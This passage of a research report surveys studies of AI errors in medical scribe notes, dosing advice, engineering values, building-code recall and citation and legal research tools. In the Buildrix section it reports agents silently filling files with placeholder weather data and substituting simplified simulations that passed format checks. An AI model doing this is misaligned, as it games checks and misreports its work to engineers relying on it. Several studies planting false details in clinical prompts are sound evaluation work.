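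Will Falk, a Toronto consultant who has written about AI in Canadian healthcare, objected that the audit described old technology. The finding that "2024-era scribes hallucinated is not news," he told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026), and every serious deployment assumes that a clinician will review the notes. He is right that the results say little about the scribes on sale now. But the Amsterdam examples come from an article published in October 2026, so wrong drug names have not disappeared. (Its authors give no error rate, and describe medication capture as sometimes perfect and sometimes plainly wrong.)

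### Asking a model for a dose

Recording a medication list is a matter of hearing and copying accurately, but recommending a dose requires knowing the drug and adjusting the dose for the patient. Children and people with damaged kidneys need the most adjustment, because a child's dose usually depends on weight and failing kidneys may clear a drug so slowly that it builds up at normal doses.

*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026), a case series on precision dosing for patients with kidney impairment, reports that language models gave inaccurate and inconsistent recommendations. Inconsistency is a separate problem because if a model gives different doses for the same patient, a doctor who gets the right one has no reason to trust the next answer.

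*Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models* tested a related skill, spotting errors in prescriptions that somebody else wrote. GPT-5, GPT-4o, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini each checked 60 paediatric prescriptions in two languages for the wrong drug or wrong dosing. Accuracy ranged from 53.3 to 93.3 percent, and all four models were right in both languages on only 23 of the 60 prescriptions.

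GPT-4o scored 76.7 percent in English on these prescriptions, although an earlier study had reported 100 percent accuracy for the same model on paediatric dosing tasks. The gap is most likely due to differences between the tasks. A dose calculation from a given weight and dose per kilogram has one answer, while judging a whole prescription also requires knowing which drug suits the illness. A high score on dose calculations is therefore weak evidence that a model can judge prescriptions.

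GPT-5 was not clearly better than the older GPT-4o either. Copilot did somewhat better than both, and Gemini came last. GPT-5 has since been superseded, so these scores should not be taken as error rates for the models doctors can use at the end of 2026. They are a reason to test a new model on the particular task before relying on it.

### When the question contains a false detail

A clinician's question can contain an error, perhaps one copied from an earlier note. Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such errors in *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* by planting fabricated details in short clinical cases and asking several models about them. They counted a response as a hallucination if it elaborated on the false detail instead of flagging it as doubtful.

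The models did so in 50 to 82 percent of cases, depending on the model and the prompting method. A prompt designed to reduce the problem lowered the average rate from 66 to 44 percent. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53 to 23 percent. Omar and colleagues report that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks its words, made no significant difference.

These rates are far higher than the 1.47 percent in the GPT-4 notes, but the two experiments measured different things. In one, every case included a planted detail meant to mislead the model, while the other counted errors per sentence in ordinary summaries. The planted details show what happens after an error has got in, but not how often errors get in.

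A 2026 follow-up in *The Lancet Digital Health* placed fabricated recommendations in hospital discharge notes and other texts. Models could repeat such a recommendation as if it were standard care. According to Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers concluded that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct. *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* reports that larger models tended to be less susceptible, with exceptions.

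One kind of error can therefore lead to the other. Suppose a scribe writes 160 mg instead of 145 mg and the doctor signs the note. A colleague who later asks a model to review the patient's medicines will give it the wrong dose as a fact, in the format of a medical record. Models in these experiments tended to accept text in that format. Scribes that read the chart could also copy the error into the next note.

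### Errors in notes that people write

An AI scribe can make mistakes and still be an improvement, because people also write poor notes. A pilot study in home nursing found that nurses' records omitted about half of the patient problems that came up in conversation and a fifth of the nurses' interventions. Some omissions were deliberate, because the problems were minor or outside the nurses' role.

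Direct comparisons between people and models have had mixed results. In one of their 18 runs, Asgari and colleagues had clinicians write notes from the transcripts. The clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the model's and fewer omissions. In a separate study cited in *For the record*, which compared summaries of simulated patient records, the AI left out less than people did but invented more. *Clinical Text Summarization* found that models adapted to the task hallucinated less often than human experts. But in *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, physicians' own handoff notes scored higher than the model's for correctness (4.90 against 4.52 out of 5) and patient safety (4.50 against 4.06).

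The tasks differ enough to explain much of this. Summarising a single report is easier than deciding what matters in an emergency patient's whole stay, and adapting a model to one task probably helps most when the task is narrow. The clinicians used for comparison also work under different conditions. A clinician writing from a transcript for a study can reread what the patient said, but a doctor at the end of a busy clinic can't.

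Asgari and colleagues say their best configurations made fewer errors than people do, citing an earlier study that found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note. They compare only the model's major errors with all the human ones, but the claim still holds when the model's minor errors are included. The last fixed-field version in the table had 3 hallucinations and 54 omissions in 25 notes, or 0.12 and 2.2 per note.

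A more serious weakness is that the team picked this version out of 18 after repeatedly revising the prompts and scoring them on mock consultations from the same collection, so some of the improvement may be specific to those consultations. Different judges also counted the human errors, possibly by a stricter standard. The result makes it plausible that a well-designed scribe can match a careful doctor on a simple consultation, but confirming this would require a fresh set of consultations, with the same judges assessing both the scribe's and the doctors' notes.

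The totals also don't show that AI and doctors tend to make different kinds of mistakes. A tired doctor is likely to forget something or write too little. Few doctors would record an examination they had not done just because it is usual for the patient's symptoms, or advise chemotherapy in a cardiology letter. Meijer and de Jong warn that readers overlook such mistakes because they do not expect them. The two used to sign junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, and found this habit unsafe with AI drafts.

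### Time saved and time spent reading

The main reason to accept these risks is the burden of paperwork. *Beyond Time Saved* cites an estimate that US physicians spend about two hours on electronic records for every hour with patients. The Amsterdam clinic measured a drop of about 30 percent in documentation time per visit, and the doctors could look at their patients instead of a keyboard.

Larger studies find smaller or less certain effects. *Beyond Time Saved* summarises a meta-analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate reduction in documentation workload, but the results varied widely and most of the studies were of low quality. According to *For the record*, a trial of two commercial scribes found that only one reduced time spent in notes compared with usual care. The review also found that studies with financial ties to the product reported time savings more consistently than those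 without.

The evidence on clinicians' wellbeing is more favourable. In the review's largest survey, the share of clinicians who met the criteria for burnout fell from 50.6 to 29.4 percent after they started using a scribe. Such surveys usually have no comparison group, and people who volunteer for a pilot may already like the technology. Still, most studies also find a benefit, and burnout also matters for safety because burnt-out doctors report more medical errors.

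Part of the time saving may come from less careful checking. In simulations, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. One study found that a scribe saved only 34 seconds per note, and another found a median saving of 2.6 minutes per appointment. These figures come from different settings, so they can't be subtracted from one another. But measuring time alone can't show whether a clinic that reports a large saving has doctors who correct drafts quickly or doctors who barely read them, and few studies measure time and errors together.

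Careful review works to some extent. *For the record* cites a 2018 study of dictated notes in which human review reduced the rate of clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. However, professional transcriptionists did part of that review, whereas in the usual AI scribe workflow the doctor is the only reviewer.

### Why harm rarely comes to light

There is little public evidence on harm to patients. Leung, Coristine and Benis (2025), in *AI Scribes in Health Care*, note that nobody systematically collects data on how much medical scribes contribute to clinical errors or bad outcomes. According to *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a review of 30 studies of AI-written medical summaries found only one that analysed the risks to patient safety.

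*Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) describes harm caused by older speech recognition software. One record read "no vascular flow" where the doctor had said "normal vascular flow", which led to an unnecessary procedure. In another case, the software confused the location of a tumour, and surgeons operated on the wrong site. These transcription errors predate scribes built on language models, but they show that a wrong word in a note can go uncorrected through to surgery.

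AI scribes now write so many notes that some such errors probably get through. At one large US health system, more than 7,000 physicians used scribes in 2.5 million consultations over 14 months. The last fixed-field version in the GPT-4 evaluation produced two major hallucinations in 25 notes. At that rate, 2.5 million drafts would contain about 200,000 major hallucinations, and 2,000 would remain in signed notes if doctors caught 99 percent of them. This calculation applies results from a tiny simulated sample to a different product, so the true figure could be far lower or higher. Still, it suggests that a lack of reported cases is poor evidence of safety.

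Such errors are hard to detect because no opposing party checks a medical note, as one would a court filing. The next reader is usually a colleague who relies on the note, and confidentiality rules prevent outsiders from reading it. Patients who read their notes might recognise an invented symptom, but few would know that a tablet comes in 145 mg, not 160 mg. And when a patient gets worse, the illness is often enough to explain it.

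The recordings that could explain an error may also be deleted. The Amsterdam system deletes each recording a week after it produces the note, and guidance from NHS England recommends automatic deletion where appropriate. Deletion protects patients' privacy, but if somebody questions a note a month later, no recording remains to show whether the doctor misspoke, the software transcribed the words wrongly or the model added something nobody said. The doctor who signed the note is responsible for it in any case.

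Hospitals that look for errors mostly rely on the doctors who signed the notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* reports a 2024 pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them, or 4.7 percent, for hallucinations, omissions and potential harm. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited a random selection of their own notes and found hallucinations and omissions infrequent. They considered the scribe safe as long as someone examined every note. Self-audit is inexpensive and the reviewer was in the room, but a doctor who overlooked an invented finding when signing may well overlook it again.

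Doctors' corrections also leave no public record, whereas a journal publishes a notice when it corrects a paper. A doctor who deletes "continue chemotherapy" from a draft just signs the corrected version. Vendors can measure how much of each draft doctors change, as the vendor in the 2024 pilot did, but that figure includes changes of style as well as corrected errors.

### What regulators and buyers require

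Rules for scribes depend on whether a country treats them as medical devices or as office software. Most scribes in the United States have no specific Food and Drug Administration oversight because they often count as administrative tools, according to Topaz and colleagues. This classification makes sense for software that only types what a doctor dictates, but it fits less well when the software selects what to include and can add findings that did not come from the visit.

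England has gone further. The Auditor General of Ontario notes that in April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and health professionals to use only scribes registered with the medicines regulator as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class. The NHS has also published a register of suppliers, but *For the record* describes it as self-certified, so a listing means that a company has declared its compliance, not that an independent body has measured its error rate.

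In Ontario, the main control was the purchasing process, which gave accuracy little weight. Supply Ontario scored bidders out of 530 points, with 20 points (4 percent) for the accuracy of the notes and 159 for a business presence in the province. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a vendor could get zero for it and still reach the 371 points needed for approval. The approved vendors averaged 12 out of 20 on accuracy.

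The vendors also produced their test notes in private. They had to declare that nobody had edited the notes, but they could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result. If any did, the true error rates in 2024 were higher than the audit suggests. Falk's objection about outdated software does not apply to this part of the audit, because a process that gives accuracy so little weight could approve a poor scribe in any year.

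Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future purchases and to consider live demonstrations. It refused to give accuracy, bias and security more weight, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together already weighted them appropriately. A minimum score is probably the more useful change, since it stops a vendor from offsetting a low score for bad notes with points for having a local office.

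The auditors also found that the software did not require doctors to confirm they had checked a note, although under the guidelines they were supposed to review it. Supply Ontario will ask vendors whether future systems can require confirmation. This would make responsibility clearer, but a doctor can click a button without reading the note, just as LoDuca signed a brief without reading the cases it cited.

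## Wrong values and standards in engineering documents

Engineers sign and seal drawings, calculations and specifications, but these documents seldom become public. Tests provide fairly good evidence of how models handle technical values, but there is very little evidence of how many wrong values have got into real designs.

### What the public record holds

CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures) is a British scheme that the Institution of Structural Engineers (IStructE) helped to found. According to IStructE's *CROSS*, engineers can use it to report safety concerns and near misses in confidence. It does not seem to have published any report on calculations or specifications written by a language model. Its recent software reports concern conventional programs. For example, IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* mentions an unsafe flat slab design that resulted from software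 modelling problems.

Licensing boards and courts may have dealt with invented clauses or component ratings, but engineering seems to have no database like Charlotin's that collects such cases. The best-documented case from the construction industry is still Exdrog's road maintenance bid, which involved two invented tax rulings.

Few cases would probably become public even if such errors were common. A calculation goes to a client, a checker and sometimes a building authority, and none of them normally publishes it. If the checker finds a wrong value before construction, the engineer corrects the drawing and nobody has much reason to report it. If the error costs money, the parties may settle confidentially. According to IStructE, CROSS also keeps the names of projects and products confidential, so a published report about an AI tool might not name the tool.

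### An ethics opinion on AI-assisted drawings

The most detailed account of AI in engineering documents is *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice*, an opinion from the ethics board of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE). The opinion concerns an environmental engineer, "Engineer A", and does not say whether the facts come from a real dispute.

A client hired Engineer A to write a report on a groundwater contaminant and to prepare plans and specifications for changes to groundwater infrastructure. Engineer A was technically strong but not a confident writer, and the mentor who used to review the drafts had retired. Engineer A used AI software for both jobs. The engineer checked key facts in the report against journal articles, but gave the design documents only a cursory review and made a few adjustments to suit the site. The client found the report satisfactory,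 though it read as if two people had written it. The client also found that the design documents had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features required by local regulations.

The board considered whether each use of AI was ethical and whether Engineer A should have told the client. It found the work on the report partly ethical. Engineer A was competent and had checked the text, but had also put the client's private information into an open AI system without permission and left out technical citations. The board found that using the drafting tool was not unethical in itself, but that Engineer A acted unethically by sealing its output without keeping "responsible charge" of the work.

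The board concluded that Engineer A had no duty to disclose the use of AI unless the contract required it. This is hard to reconcile with its own discussion, where it said the AI's contribution warranted disclosure under the rule on giving credit. Disclosure is presumably the safer choice for an engineer.

Responsible charge is a stricter standard than the one lawyers face. A lawyer can satisfy Rule 11 by making a reasonable inquiry before signing, even if someone else wrote the brief. NSPE requires active engagement "from conception to completion" and says that reviewing finished drawings is not enough if the engineer wasn't involved in the design. On a literal reading, an engineer could check every dimension in an AI-generated plan and still fail to meet the standard. The board compares the tool to an intern, who should get guidelines and constraints from the engineer before starting work.

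### What the profession fears

IStructE's *Calculation models*, a guide to using language models in structural engineering, advises engineers to treat a model as an inexperienced, overconfident junior who is unlikely to ask for help. It warns that models often produce equations that do not exist, so engineers should keep the design code on hand. It also lists non-existent clauses, arithmetic mistakes and misapplied units as possible errors. That list is a ChatGPT answer that IStructE checked and reproduced in June 2025, so it shows which errors the institution considers plausible and is not a survey of errors.

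The guide tells engineers to ask for one formula at a time, such as the bending resistance of a beam, with its clause and equation number. Naser's experiments suggest that asking for references encourages a model to invent them. The advice is probably still right, since a formula without a clause number is harder to look up, but engineers who follow it need to look up the clause. IStructE also says that engineers can't currently rely on models as independent checkers.

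*Leading Through AI Risk* (2026), by the American Council of Engineering Companies (ACEC) Research Institute, draws on interviews with 21 people, including leaders of engineering firms, public clients, insurers, lawyers, licensing officials and technology suppliers. Hallucinations were among the dozens of risks they discussed, and technical reliability is one of the eight risk areas in the resulting framework. The groups agreed that engineers remain responsible for their work however they use AI. Many participants thought that adopting AI too slowly might be the greater long-term risk.

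The institute chose its 21 participants for their range of experience and says the study does not measure how common their views are. The study also can't show how often models put wrong values into designs, because participants may worry about invented clauses without having seen one.

### One wrong weight with three possible causes

In a hypothetical example, a company plans to hang 40 identical panels from a rig rated at 440 kg. The plan lists each panel at 11 kg, which uses the full rating. Each panel actually weighs 16 kg, so the load is 640 kg.

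actual load ÷ rating = planned share of the rating × (true weight ÷ entered weight)

= 1 × (16 ÷ 11) ≈ 1.45

The rig is about 45 percent over its rating. If the planner had used no more than 11/16 of the rating, or about 69 percent, the same mistake would have left the load within it. (Ratings normally include a safety margin, so the rig might hold, but the planner would be using up that margin without knowing it.)

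If nobody gave the model a datasheet, it may have fabricated the 11 kg figure from a typical weight for a panel of that size. If the datasheet listed 11 kg for an indoor version and 16 kg for an outdoor one, the model may have read the wrong row. Or it may have read every component weight correctly and added them up wrongly. The plan lists 11 kg in all three cases, but the remedy differs. A reviewer can trace a misreading to a row or a bad sum to a line of arithmetic, but an invented weight has no source to trace.

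### Recalling a building code from memory

*Towards a Benchmark for Fire Safety Code Interpretation* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of recall. It tested 12 models on 400 multiple-choice and 100 open questions about Hong Kong's fire safety code, without giving them the code. One open question describes a restaurant for about 80 people whose main exit door swings inward. Answering it correctly requires recalling the rule that doors serving more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape.

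Local architects and fire engineers rated the open answers of five systems, two of which were the same Gemini model with and without extra reasoning. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Model | Multiple choice, Hong Kong named | Multiple choice, no place named | Expert rating of open answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 86.0 | 81.3 | 65.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 89.3 | 86.0 | 64.1 |
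| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.5 | 85.8 | 61.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 80.5 | 78.8 | 57.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.5 | 73.0 | 57.4 |

The open answers are a better guide to professional use than the multiple-choice ones, because an engineer writing a specification has to supply the right answer without a list of options. All five systems scored higher for clarity than for accuracy.

The fabrication rate can't be calculated from the average ratings, because different mixes of errors can produce the same average. An answer scored 100 if it was fully accurate, 80 if it cited a real but irrelevant clause, 60 if it omitted something critical, 30 if it contained fabricated content and 0 if it fundamentally misunderstood the rule. A model could average 65 by answering half the questions perfectly and inventing content in the other half, or by answering one in eight perfectly and omitting something critical from the rest,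 without inventing anything. Qiu and colleagues do say that most of the answers had major issues.

The researchers also dropped 32 of the 100 open questions because the experts disagreed widely on them, and some raters became more sceptical once they knew that AI had written the answers. The small differences between models therefore mean little.

Most models did worse on the multiple-choice questions when the prompt did not mention Hong Kong. The score of Grok-4, which can search the web, fell from 90 to 83.8 percent. Some of the wrong answers may have come from other countries' rules. For example, a door width from an American standard could be correct in the United States but wrong for a building in Hong Kong.

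According to *MMArch* (2026), AECBench also tests building-code knowledge in text. The similarly named AEC-Bench is a different test that covers work on drawings.

### Choosing the right value from a document

Giving the model the right document reduces the need to guess, but a datasheet can contain several similar values for different temperatures, operating modes or product versions. In *Faithful and Complete LLM-Assisted Automated Construction of Hierarchical Hardware Knowledge Graphs*, Qiao and Dick (2026) had GPT-5.4 extract the specifications from 20 electronic component datasheets totaling 1,040 pages. When the model processed a whole datasheet in one pass, the text it cited supported 76.1 percent of the specifications it reported. When software split the datasheet into small pieces and the model worked in stages, the figure was 98.8 percent.

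The remaining 23.9 percent in the one-pass test were not all invented, because a specification failed if the quoted passage did not support it, even if it was correct and appeared elsewhere in the datasheet. The staged method also had an easier test, because its evidence was all the text the model had been reading, while the one-pass method had to quote the exact words. The methods differed much more in how many specifications they omitted. The one-pass method produced about 2,100 supported specifications, and the staged method about 17,200.

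In *LLM-Driven, Datasheet-Aware Automated Hardware Compatibility Verification* (2026), the same researchers then tested whether a model could use such values to decide if components would work together. They used seven electronic designs and 34 datasheets. To connect a sensor to a processor, for instance, an engineer has to check that the sensor's lowest voltage for "high" is at least the lowest voltage the processor accepts as "high", and that the sensor's highest voltage does not exceed what the processor can take.

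| Method | Checks done correctly |
|---|---|
| Upload the datasheets and ask whether the parts are compatible | 14.9% |
| The same, with explicit rules for each check | 62.7% |
| Staged process that gives the model only the relevant values | 97.5% |

Under the strict scoring, a check counted as wrong even if the model reached the right conclusion, if it used the wrong voltage. This makes sense, because a lucky match is no evidence that the model will get the next design right. The 14.9 percent figure is also harsh because nobody had told the model which checks to make, and many of its failures were checks it had skipped.

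Even with explicit rules, the model sometimes combined values that did not belong together. In one case it paired the current rating of pins that tolerate 5 volts with the voltage limits of pins that run at 3.3 volts. Both values were in the datasheet, but no pin had that combination. Qiao and Dick found no values from outside the documents under any of the three methods. At least in this test, having the datasheets seems to have kept the model from inventing values, though it still misread some.

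In the staged process, the model also names the stored entry for a value instead of retyping the value, and a conventional program fetches the number and does the arithmetic. Qiao and Dick designed it this way because models can alter numbers while copying them.

Construction drawings are harder because a number's meaning can depend on its position on the sheet. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 196 tasks on real drawings and project documents. Experts had planted errors in many of the tasks, such as a swapped specification value. The test therefore measures whether a model notices wrong values rather than whether it would write them.

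Agents with ordinary tools scored from 26 to 55 out of 100, depending on the model, at finding conflicts between specifications and drawings. They scored from 50 to 71.8 when they had software that converts drawings into structured text. No agent scored above 23.1 at reviewing submittals, in which a contractor proposes particular products for approval, partly because the agents reported many problems that did not exist. Three of the four researchers work for Nomic, which makes the conversion software, but they also report tasks where the software lowered scores. The test included only 16 conflict tasks, and each agent tried each one once.

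In 77 percent of runs across the benchmark, the agents extracted plain text from the drawings, discarding the layout. When agents had to follow a line from a note to the part it described, they scored 5 percent on average. An agent that cannot follow that line may read "16 kg" correctly but assign it to the wrong panel.

### Faulty calculations and placeholder results

Geng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Multi-Agent Architecture to Reduce Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, gave models 20 problems, each describing a building frame with its dimensions, loads and material properties. The models had to turn each description into input for a conventional analysis program, which did the mathematics. Because the problems supplied all the values, the test isolates errors in setting up a calculation.

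An earlier system, in which several models worked in sequence, made no errors on frames three bays wide but succeeded in only six of ten attempts on some five-bay frames. The new system divides the work into smaller steps, applies fixed rules and checks for faults such as duplicate parts. It was run ten times on each of 20 problems and failed only twice, once on each of two problems. These were simple, regular frames, and real buildings can need far more steps.

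Newer models can do much longer jobs. *Buildrix* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running models such as Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on eight projects that building engineers had already completed, including energy models and occupancy forecasts. With clear instructions, the agents averaged 78 out of 100, against 84 for the engineers. The agents took about nine minutes per run, while the engineers reported taking 8 to 160 hours. The researchers accepted a task only if the engineer's own result met every passing threshold, which guaranteed the engineers a 100 percent success rate.

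Thirty of the 143 runs with clear instructions failed. The researchers' AI grader attributed nine of these failures to execution mistakes, a category that includes wrong units and misread data as well as software bugs and wrong file formats.

The most worrying results came from runs where the agent could not get the data or software it needed. Some agents had no network access for a task that required downloading weather data. In nine runs, the agent filled the files with placeholder values, which passed the format checks and scored 50 out of 100. In eight runs of another task, the agent replaced the required building simulation with a simplified model and delivered a placeholder instead of a working simulation file. Jiang and colleagues say that stronger models make failure less visible.

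An agent that clearly labels its values as placeholders is abstaining, which an engineer can handle. Without that label the values are fabrications, but a format check passes both. A grading scheme can also reward agents for inventing missing values, as when it gives half marks for weather data that nobody collected.

### Why errors in conventional software are easier to trace

Wrong values also occur in ordinary engineering software. A safety report by CROSS (2026) describes how an engineer found erroneous data for a steel section in the database of a structural analysis program. A user of Autodesk's Robot program described a similar fault in *Incorrect cross-sectional area of HSS columns in Robot CSA S16 implementation*. The program appeared to overstate the cross-sectional area of some hollow steel columns, and therefore their strength, by about 10 percent. The user found the error by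 comparing the program's figures with the Canadian steel code.

Everyone who selects that column in the same version of the program should get the same wrong area, so one comparison with the code is enough to expose the fault for all of them. A firm can then search its past projects for the affected section. Software makers can also publish the details. Bentley's *List of critical and high severity defects identified in STAAD.Pro V22* gives each defect an issue number, the first affected version and the version that fixed it.

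Some faults are regular enough to write as a formula. In Bentley's *Error Corrections*, the company says that one program overstated certain loads from sloping beams by a factor that depended on the cosine of the slope:

reported load = correct load ÷ cos(slope)

On a 10-degree slope, the reported load would be about 1.5 percent too high. An engineer could correct an old calculation by hand or decide the error was too small to matter.

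An invented value has no issue number, and the AI may give a different value next time. In Geng's test of the earlier system, the same description of a frame produced a correct structural model on some attempts and a faulty one on others. Finding that one answer matches the code is therefore little evidence that the next one will.

A wrong steel area in a software database affects every design that uses the section until somebody notices, while a language model's mistakes may be scattered across projects. Fixes to the software reach only people who install them, and CROSS (2025) published a concern about outdated software that may be giving unsafe results. Still, a firm that learns of a database error knows which designs to reopen. For more demanding checks, IStructE wants designers to record which language model they used. That record would help a firm find the affected projects, but it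 wouldn't show which values the model had made up.

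## Experiments that ask models for references and legal research

Someone auditing published papers can rarely tell whether a model wrote a particular false reference. In an experiment, researchers know which model wrote each reference and what the prompt said. They can change one condition at a time, such as the topic or access to search, and measure the effect.

### How the experiments work

Researchers usually give a model a set of topics and ask for a short literature review or a list of papers on each. They look up every reference in catalogues such as PubMed or Crossref. They score whether the paper exists separately from whether the reference is accurate, because a reader can still find a real paper when the reference gives the wrong page number.

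Walters and Wilder (2023) set the pattern for later experiments with *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write literature reviews on 42 topics from many fields and checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18 percent. According to Rao and Callison-Burch's summary, GPT-3.5 got the volume, issue or page numbers wrong in 34 percent of its references to real works, and GPT-4 did so in 13 percent. OpenAI has long since replaced both models, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

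Other early studies defined the errors differently. Chelli and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard for papers that would fit 11 published medical reviews. They counted a reference as hallucinated if at least two of its title, first author and year were wrong. A real paper cited with the wrong first author and year would count as hallucinated, so their rates include both corrupted citations of real papers and citations of papers that don't exist.

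### How the matching rule changes the result

Naser's audit of ten models shows how much depends on the definition. It tested small and mid-sized models, such as GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, without web search. The prompt told them to list at least eight papers and to cite only papers they were confident existed. Software compared each of the 69,557 references with three catalogues and gave it a score out of 100:

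score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. In the main analysis, a reference needed 80 points to count as real.

If a paper's title has ten different words and the model leaves out a four-word subtitle, a reference with the right authors and year scores 60 × 0.6 + 20 + 20 = 76. It counts as hallucinated, although any reader could find the paper. A reference with the exact title and year but entirely wrong authors scores 80 and passes.

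Naser also reports results for a threshold of 65, which lowers the rates considerably.

| Model | Below 80 points | Below 65 points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.3% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5-nano | 23.3% | 17.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 11.4% | 9.3% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 48.8% | 19.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.8% | 22.8% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 49.4% | 18.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.5% | 11.8% |
| All ten models | 41.7% | 17.4% |

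The lower threshold is probably the better guide to whether a paper exists. Naser had another model search the web for 75 of the references that scored between 65 and 79, and it found that 71 were real. Only 6 percent of the references that scored below 80, or about 2.5 percent of all references, resembled nothing in the catalogues. Most of the others below 80 were distorted versions of real papers.

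The totals include a second task, which should rarely produce invented references because the models picked five papers from a list in the prompt. When the models had to recall papers, 55.0 percent of the "seminal" ones and 74.1 percent of the "recent" ones scored below 80, compared with 41.7 percent overall. The easier task probably lowered the overall figure. It may also make the two GPT-5 models look more reliable than they are, because they gave fewer than half as many references as GPT-4o-mini, so papers from the list could make up more of their total.

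Naser's conclusion that asking for references induces fabrication has a more serious problem. His control prompts, which produced no citations, explicitly told the models not to cite papers, authors or references. The result shows that the models followed that instruction, but not what they would have done without it. Asking for sources may well lead models to invent them, as it did for Schwartz in the Avianca case, but this experiment is weak evidence of this.

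### When the model can search the web

Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with web search on. They gave each model the title and first author of a real paper and asked for a full reference in BibTeX, a format that reference software can read. This mainly tested whether the models got the details of the reference right. About half of the references had at least one error, and the error rate depended heavily on how well known the paper was.

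| Papers | Fields correct | References correct in every field, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Highly cited, 2010 to 2022 | 92.7% | 60.3 to 68.2% |
| Rarely cited, 2015 to 2025 | 82.0% | 42.7 to 49.6% |
| Published in 2025 or 2026 | 65.0% | 23.0 to 39.3% |

The models searched for 97.4 percent of the papers, so failure to search cannot explain the drop. Rao and Callison-Burch think that a model often finds the right paper and then writes its details from memory instead of copying them. They could not confirm this because the companies' search tools do not show where each field came from. More searching did not guarantee better results. For the newest papers, GPT-5 consulted a median of 50 sources per reference and got 56.9 percent of fields right, while Gemini consulted 8 and got 83.4 percent.

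Most of the faulty references were still usable. Of the 1,372 with an error, 65 percent had only one or two faulty fields, and just 14 drew three or more fields from the wrong source. However, the scoring checked only the first author's surname. Requiring every surname to be right cut accuracy on the author field from 90.7 to 79.6 percent.

The researchers then tried to correct the errors with clibib, a program that fetches a paper's record from publishers' databases. In one version, GPT-5 and Claude could call the program while they searched. This raised the share of fully correct references from 46.1 to 69.2 percent for GPT-5 and from 53.0 to 70.4 percent for Claude. It fixed 49.2 percent of missing fields but only 18.1 percent of fabricated ones, and it introduced errors into 4.8 percent of the fields that had been correct.

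In the other version, software fetched the record after the model had finished, and the model then corrected its reference field by field. The share of fully correct references across all three models rose from 50.9 to 78.3 percent, and only 0.8 percent of correct fields got worse. Rao and Callison-Burch attribute the improvement to separating searching from revising. But the software also appears to have had the advantage of looking papers up by the web address or identifier in the test's own data. When the models did their own searching, they had to find those themselves, as an ordinary user would.

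In a simpler experiment that supports the same conclusion, described by Rao and Callison-Burch, Szeider (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 vague descriptions of 104 computer-science papers. With web search alone, 28.2 percent of the model's references were perfect. That rose to 82.7 percent when the model could find the paper in a database and software exported the record directly. Qiao and Dick's staged process for electronic components relies on the same principle.

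These experiments all date from spring 2026 or earlier, so they don't cover models released later that year.

### Why retrieval should help lawyers and how it fails

Legal research tools use retrieval to answer questions from a database of cases and statutes. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, compare this to an open-book exam. A model asked when a court decided an obscure case may produce a plausible year from memory, but if it has the court record, it only has to copy the date.

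The researchers wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them publicly before testing any system. Eighty were general research questions, such as bar exam problems, and 70 had answers that depended on the place or date. Thirty asked for simple facts, and 22 contained a false premise. The researchers put the questions to three commercial tools and to GPT-4, which had no access to a database. An answer counted as hallucinated if it made a false claim or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the system refused to answer, did not address the question or gave no source for its main points.

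Lexis+ AI answered 65 percent of the questions accurately and hallucinated on 17 percent. Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research was accurate on 42 percent and hallucinated on 33 percent. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, also makes Ask Practical Law AI. That tool hallucinated about as often as Lexis+ AI, but more than 60 percent of its answers were incomplete, so more than four in ten of its complete answers were hallucinated. LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026) gives GPT-4's rate as 43 percent, so the legal tools did better than a general chatbot but were still far from reliable.

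Retrieval can fail by finding the wrong document. The researchers asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. It offered a real case called Luther v. Locke, perhaps because the name matched. Most search systems look for similar wording, but a legal text that closely matches a question can still come from the wrong state or decade.

A legal research tool can also find a relevant document and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Lexis+ AI answered a question on abortion law with the "undue burden" standard from Planned Parenthood v. Casey, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. Its answer linked to a real case that described Casey and was still good law. A lawyer who checked only whether the linked case existed and remained valid would have missed the error.

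Finally, the model can add material that is in no document. Westlaw's tool quoted a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist, so the model presumably composed it. Magesh and colleagues also warn that a model may follow a general rule even when the search has found an exception, because its training data may have contained far more text about the general rule.

### The dispute over "hallucination-free"

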